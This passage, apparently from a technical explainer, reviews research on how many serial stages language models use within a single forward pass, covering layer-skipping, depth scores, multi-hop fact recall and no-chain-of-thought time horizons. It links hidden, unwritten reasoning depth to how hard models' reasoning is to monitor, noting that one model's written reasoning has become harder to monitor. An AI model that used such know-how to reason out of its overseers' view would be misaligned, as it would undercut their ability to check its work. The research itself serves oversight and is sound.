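One reason for the slow growth is that developers can add width instead. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for an example with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them used at a time. The same tool gives 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The example has only 28 layers, with 64 experts in each.

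Two recent open models are deeper than their layer counts suggest. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that updates a stored state from token to token, and Sheffield and colleagues regard its added depth as a modest concern for people who monitor models' reasoning. They consider the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in their measure. Each of that model's 61 layers repeats two small normalisation procedures many times, which adds about 12,200 operations in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do sophisticated reasoning. These procedures would add no stages to a traced circuit, where normalisation counts as zero.

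According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly responded to concerns about the design of GPT-6 Astra by saying that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some reports had suggested that Astra is a looped transformer, which would make it easier to add depth.

Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit OpenAI's comparison. They also note that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Greater depth could be part of the cause, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. OpenAI's statement gives Astra's depth only as a ratio to GPT-4's, which isn't public either, so outsiders can't convert it into a number of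 stages.

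## Whole-model experiments on how much depth is used

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so its architecture allows up to 160 serial stages. The longest traced paths in the circuits counted so far have between two and eight stages. But each of those circuits covers one narrow task, and researchers mostly publish the tasks they manage to trace. Another approach is to disturb every layer in turn and measure how much of the later computation depends on it. This covers everything the model computes on a prompt, including the parts nobody has traced, but it doesn't identify individual heads.

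### Many paths of different strength

The idea behind these experiments is older than large language models. In *Residual networks behave like ensembles of relatively shallow networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie studied networks whose blocks add their outputs to a running sum, as transformer layers do. With an input $x$ and two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$, the output is

$$y = x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big).$$

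The input can reach the output by skipping both blocks, by passing through either block alone, or by passing through $f_1$ and then $f_2$. Two blocks therefore give four paths, and $n$ blocks give $2^n$. Removing one block eliminates only half of the paths.

Llama 3.1 70B has 160 such blocks, counting attention and MLP layers separately, and the typical path goes through about 80 of them. But the paths differ in strength. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that every block is linear and passes on a tenth as much signal as the direct route around it. A path through $k$ blocks then has a strength of $0.1^k$, and the average path length weighted by strength is

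$$160 \times \frac{0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 15.$$

Under these assumptions, most of the computation in a 160-block network would happen on paths about 15 blocks long. Real blocks aren't linear, so their paths don't separate this neatly. A weak path can also determine an answer, as the discussion of pruned attribution graphs showed.

### Skipping one layer

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested how much the layers of trained language models build on one another. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B with ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. They chose maths because earlier researchers had found that models can lose many layers with little harm on most tasks, but not on maths.

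They first ran the model normally and stored the residual stream $h_l$ at the input of every layer. Then they ran it again without layer $s$, let the later layers respond, and stored the new residual stream $\bar{h}_l$. For each later layer $l$, they measured how much its contribution had changed:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}.$$

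A value near 0 means that layer $l$ writes almost the same thing with or without layer $s$, and a value near 1 means that the change is as large as layer $l$'s normal contribution. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over all tokens and prompts, because a model might use some late layers only for the rare problems that need them.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed much of what the later layers wrote, while skipping one in the second half changed much less, even though the second-half layers mattered about as much for the prediction. The late layers therefore seem to work mostly in parallel, each adjusting the next-token probabilities using what the first half left in the residual stream, which makes these 40 layers closer to one very wide stage than to 40 stages in series.

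In another version, the researchers skipped the layer only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. This is partly due to the architecture, because a late layer's output can reach later tokens only through the few layers above it.

Other measures change near the middle of the model. The layers' contributions become smaller relative to the residual stream. Most layers in the first half tend to erase what is already in the stream, while those in the second half tend to strengthen it. Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers seem to store information at each token without building on earlier tokens, until a layer around the 40th gathers most of that information at once.

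Skipping a layer also can't separate direct effects from relayed ones. If skipping layer 10 changes layer 30, the effect may have passed through layer 20. To find the direct links, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the inputs of later layers without letting the resulting changes spread. This is much like path patching with whole layers instead of heads. Across tokens, they found a few strong links, often between layers far apart, as we would expect from mechanisms such as induction heads. So a model whose late layers depend little on one another overall can still contain particular serial links that matter a lot.

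### The depth score

If a model solves a problem step by step, a problem with more steps should make more use of later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues took each layer's average effect on all later layers at later tokens, called it $e_l$, and computed a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

One measure of how much depth a model uses is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer matters. This score was calculated for MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain together up to four facts, and for MATH, a set of hard maths problems graded by difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with the number of facts chained together or with the difficulty of the maths, and the smaller Llama and Qwen 3 models gave the same result.

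The flat score is good evidence that extra hops don't push the computation much deeper into the model, but it is weaker evidence against a few extra stages. If each hop takes one attention stage and one MLP stage, a four-hop question needs only four more stages than a two-hop question, and those fit into two of the model's 80 layers. A shift that small could easily fail to show up in a weighted average over all 80 layers, based on 20 examples.

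Averaging over later layers can hide a serial link too. Suppose removing layer 60 changes layer 65's contribution by 80% and the contributions of the other 19 later layers by 5% each. Layer 60 then gets an importance of about 9%, even though it is essential to one link in a chain. Taking the maximum over tokens avoids diluting a rare but important token, but the most sensitive token then sets the value, even if it is unrelated to the question's hops.

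The depth score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it would mostly miss a chain of steps within the last token, such as the MLP layers of the greater-than circuit.

A separate test on individual prompts avoids some of these problems. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's residual stream at one layer with an uninformative average, to find out how deep into the model that token still matters. On an arithmetic prompt, all the tokens mattered about equally to Llama 3.1 8B until the middle of the model and hardly at all afterwards. If the model did one operation at a time, the numbers for the last operation should matter until later layers than the others. However, the model might gather all the numbers at the last token early and then do the operations there in sequence, as in many attribution graphs. The results for a two-hop question were less clear.

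### Deeper models as stretched models

Csordás and colleagues also asked whether a deeper model computes things that a shallower one doesn't. They compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. The 1,344 maps took about 80 days of computing time on a single GPU.

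Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the smaller model corresponded to the middle of the larger one. This suggests that the larger model doesn't use its 20 extra layers for new kinds of computation, which should have made some of its layers hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model. It seems to spread the same computation over more layers, in which case having more layers doesn't mean that it does more steps of reasoning.

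This result comes from one pair of models, and it describes the residual stream as a whole. A map can predict most of the stream well and still miss a small signal that a serial chain depends on, such as a pointer to one name.

Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, those with more layers scored higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for the length of the models' vectors and the size of their MLP layers. The extra layers could help by making finer adjustments to the final probabilities, or by providing more places to store facts, which would make it more likely that the model can look up two facts in the right order.

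Training also affects how a model uses its layers. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic also raised its measured depth, but mostly by changing how it used the last one or two tokens before the answer. A transformer can therefore learn to spread the steps of a calculation over its layers, but ordinary pretraining on text seems to encourage this much less.

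### A replication and a partial rebuttal

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) repeated the analysis on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also tested versions trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The paper defines effective depth as the layer at which a model switches from composing new features to refining its prediction.

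They found that effective depth stays at roughly the same fraction of total depth as models get larger. It was no greater in the models trained on written reasoning, and it changed little between everyday language questions (HellaSwag), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (AIME24). But the measured effective depth depends heavily on how they locate the switch. Two of their measures use the logit lens to read a prediction from each intermediate layer. The results below are for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers.

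| Sign of the switch | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers start to strengthen features instead of erasing them | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| The difference between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| The top five tokens of the two predictions start to overlap by more than 0.3 | 61 | 59 | 60 |

The measures differ by up to 18 layers for the same model and task. By the second measure, the switch in one of the smallest models came at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The measures could detect a large change in the use of depth but not a change of a few stages.

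Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, argue that the earlier experiments were not controlled enough to find such differences, because they averaged their measures over many answer tokens and defined difficulty only loosely. Averaging matters because the tokens of an answer take different amounts of work. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the first token of a recalled fact needs more depth than the rest. Once a model has written the first part of a name, it can often complete the name without repeating the lookup.

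Curth and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on short family stories whose answer is always a single token. In a two-hop story, for example, Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. They generated 100 stories for each length from two to ten hops. There are 14 possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

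In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer started to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no gap, but they also did badly on the task. A model that can't combine the relations has no long chain of steps to detect, so the missing gap is weak evidence about how a successful model would do the task.

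Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at one token and layer to see whether the original answer returned. In longer stories, information generally began to spread from the changed word at earlier layers. The models therefore seem to use more layers to move information between tokens when the chain of relations is longer. This is limited evidence that depth use adapts to the problem, and they present it as such.

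They found clearer evidence after fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they retrained all the weights, the answers to harder stories appeared later in the network. When they made only small changes to the attention weights, the answers appeared at similar depths for every length, although patching showed that these models also used more layers to mix information for longer chains. Only the lightly changed models kept their accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 hops. These longer stories don't necessarily require many more stages, because brothers and sisters can often be left out of the chain without changing the answer, and models can in principle combine neighbouring relations in parallel.

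### Recalling two facts in one pass

Unlike the family stories, which put every fact in the prompt, latent multi-hop tests require models to recall the facts from training. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model can first identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two hops.

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without taking both hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and her name appears near "United States" so often that a model could answer correctly without knowing the year. It could also guess a country that is often the answer. Their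 test set, SOCRATES, leaves out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. This makes a memorised pair much less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody can search the full training data of most commercial models.

Invented facts provide a stricter control. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after being trained on invented facts, failed to answer questions that combined two of them but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. No earlier text could contain the combined answer, so the successes are strong evidence that the models composed two facts. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model might lack the stages for a second lookup, or fine-tuning might store new facts in a form or place that the second lookup can't reach.

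### Second hops that start too late

The order in which a model stores its facts can limit it even when it has plenty of layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024) located the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop of a two-hop question) in early layers and the second hop in later ones, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). Biran and colleagues then copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, which corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

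Copying a vector back to an earlier layer lets the model process it with layers that it has already passed. Suppose a model identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder at layer 20, but the MLP layers that store facts about his family are at layers 12 to 18. The model stores both facts but can't use them in the right order within one pass. Putting the layer 20 vector back at layer 10 lets the singer's name pass through those MLPs. The experiment's success is good evidence that the second hop depends on the first, at least for the questions it fixed. It also means a model can run out of useful depth long before it has used every layer.

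According to the same summary, earlier experiments by Yang's group found that models often identify the bridge entity internally, but found weaker evidence for the second hop. This pattern is consistent with a late second hop, although failures to recall or use the second fact could also produce it.

Longer questions complicate this account. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. They used Patchscopes, which copies a vector into a different prompt and prompts the model to generate text describing its contents. They analysed only questions for which the model correctly answered both the whole question and every single-hop part. If the hops happen in order, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. In Llama 3 8B, the average earliest layers were as follows.

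| Hops in the question | First bridge entity, at the question's subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The order fits a serial chain for two hops, but for four hops the final answer is readable first, so the model can't have obtained that early answer from the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many possibly relevant facts in parallel, at several tokens, and that later attention layers select among them. When they damaged the early recall at the last token, the right answer became less probable, especially in the weaker model and for questions with more hops.

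An early answer may be just a good guess. If a question ends by asking for a continent, for example, a model can put the right continent among its candidates before it has worked out anything else. Readings from early layers are also noisy, but the four-hop inversion in Llama 3 8B remained after Liu and colleagues filtered the outputs. Their results show that a correct four-hop answer doesn't imply four lookups in a row, though a serial chain in later layers could still pick the right candidate.

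### Recent models without written reasoning

Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, on questions it had to answer without writing any steps. It correctly answered 61% of those that asked for the last letter in the name of a place or element it first had to identify, such as the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Guessing letters at random would score about 4%, though always choosing a common last letter would do better.

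Brauer and colleagues also used a task that is harder to answer from memory. The prompt defines a set of variables, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. A model that calculates the answer step by step would get 102, 81, 243 and then 164. DeepSeek V3 answered correctly 31% of the time. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to read its residual stream at the answer position, and found the earlier values of the chain in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.

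This differs from the arithmetic result for Llama 3.1 8B, in which all tokens stopped mattering at about the same depth. The two results are compatible if a model first gathers the numbers and then calculates at the last token. The logit lens alone doesn't prove that each value causes the next, but the values come from the prompt, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

For the newest commercial models, researchers mostly report time horizons instead of accuracy by number of hops. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on maths problems without written reasoning, and that such horizons were doubling every nine months. Repeating the problem several times in the prompt often improved results substantially. Since a longer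 prompt doesn't raise the cap on serial stages, the cap can't have been the only limit on these models. But the later copies might help a model use more of its existing depth.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a broader test of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. The prompts and output formats kept the models from reasoning in text before they answered. Only the benchmarks with single-token answers are directly relevant to counting serial stages, because a longer answer gives the model several forward passes. The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain, since some come from small trials and others from Claude Opus 4.7.

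GPT-6 Astra did far better than the earlier trend predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that its time horizon without chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes, while the researchers had not expected horizons to pass 7 minutes until 2028. Astra made clear gains on tasks that seem to need serial reasoning, including lookups with several hops. Its exact horizon is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks.

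A horizon of 30 minutes doesn't translate into a number of stages, because people work through a calculation one step at a time, while a model may do many of the steps in parallel or recognise a familiar type of problem. Gains on multi-hop lookups are better evidence of longer serial chains, if the model can't guess the answer from the wording or from the last hop alone.

Astra's results may not apply to ordinary transformers either. Fortune (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, though Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, cautions that the original report may have misunderstood the technique. If Astra does loop, its design gives it a second chance to look up facts stored in early layers, which Biran and colleagues gave other models by copying vectors back. This could help a lot with multi-hop questions even if, as OpenAI has said, Astra's total depth is within a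 factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Do the results conflict?

Whole-model experiments suggest that late layers build little on one another, yet models can evidently combine facts and calculations within a single pass. Both findings can be true because multi-hop questions require only short serial chains compared with the depth of the models. If Llama 3.1 70B composed new results only in its first 40 layers, those layers would still allow 80 stages, while a four-hop question at two stages per hop would need eight.

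The steps in a short chain also have to occur in the right layers. A model could have 80 usable stages and still fail a two-hop question because the second fact comes in too early a layer. Adding another hop might therefore lower accuracy sharply without changing the depth score, especially if the model fails at the extra hop instead of computing it in a later layer.

Csordás and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the flat scores, that models don't break problems into subproblems and build on the results. This is too strong as a general claim, because the invented facts, the copied vectors and the state swap in the Dallas example are all evidence that models use intermediate results. But correct answers to long questions don't show that models do one serial lookup per hop, and the early answers that Liu and colleagues found are direct evidence of parallel recall.

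| Experiment | What it can establish about stages | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a layer | Later layers depend on the skipped layer | How many stages lie between them |
| Depth score | Harder problems don't shift the work far up the model | Short chains, and chains within the last token |
| Linear maps between models | The residual streams of two models develop in a similar order | Small signals that carry one particular result |
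| Reading intermediate values | The order in which values become readable | Whether one value produces the next |
| Copying a late vector to an early layer | An answer can depend on using the same layers again | How many heads and MLP layers the hop uses |
| Questions without known shortcuts | The model combined at least two facts | Whether extra facts came in series or in parallel |
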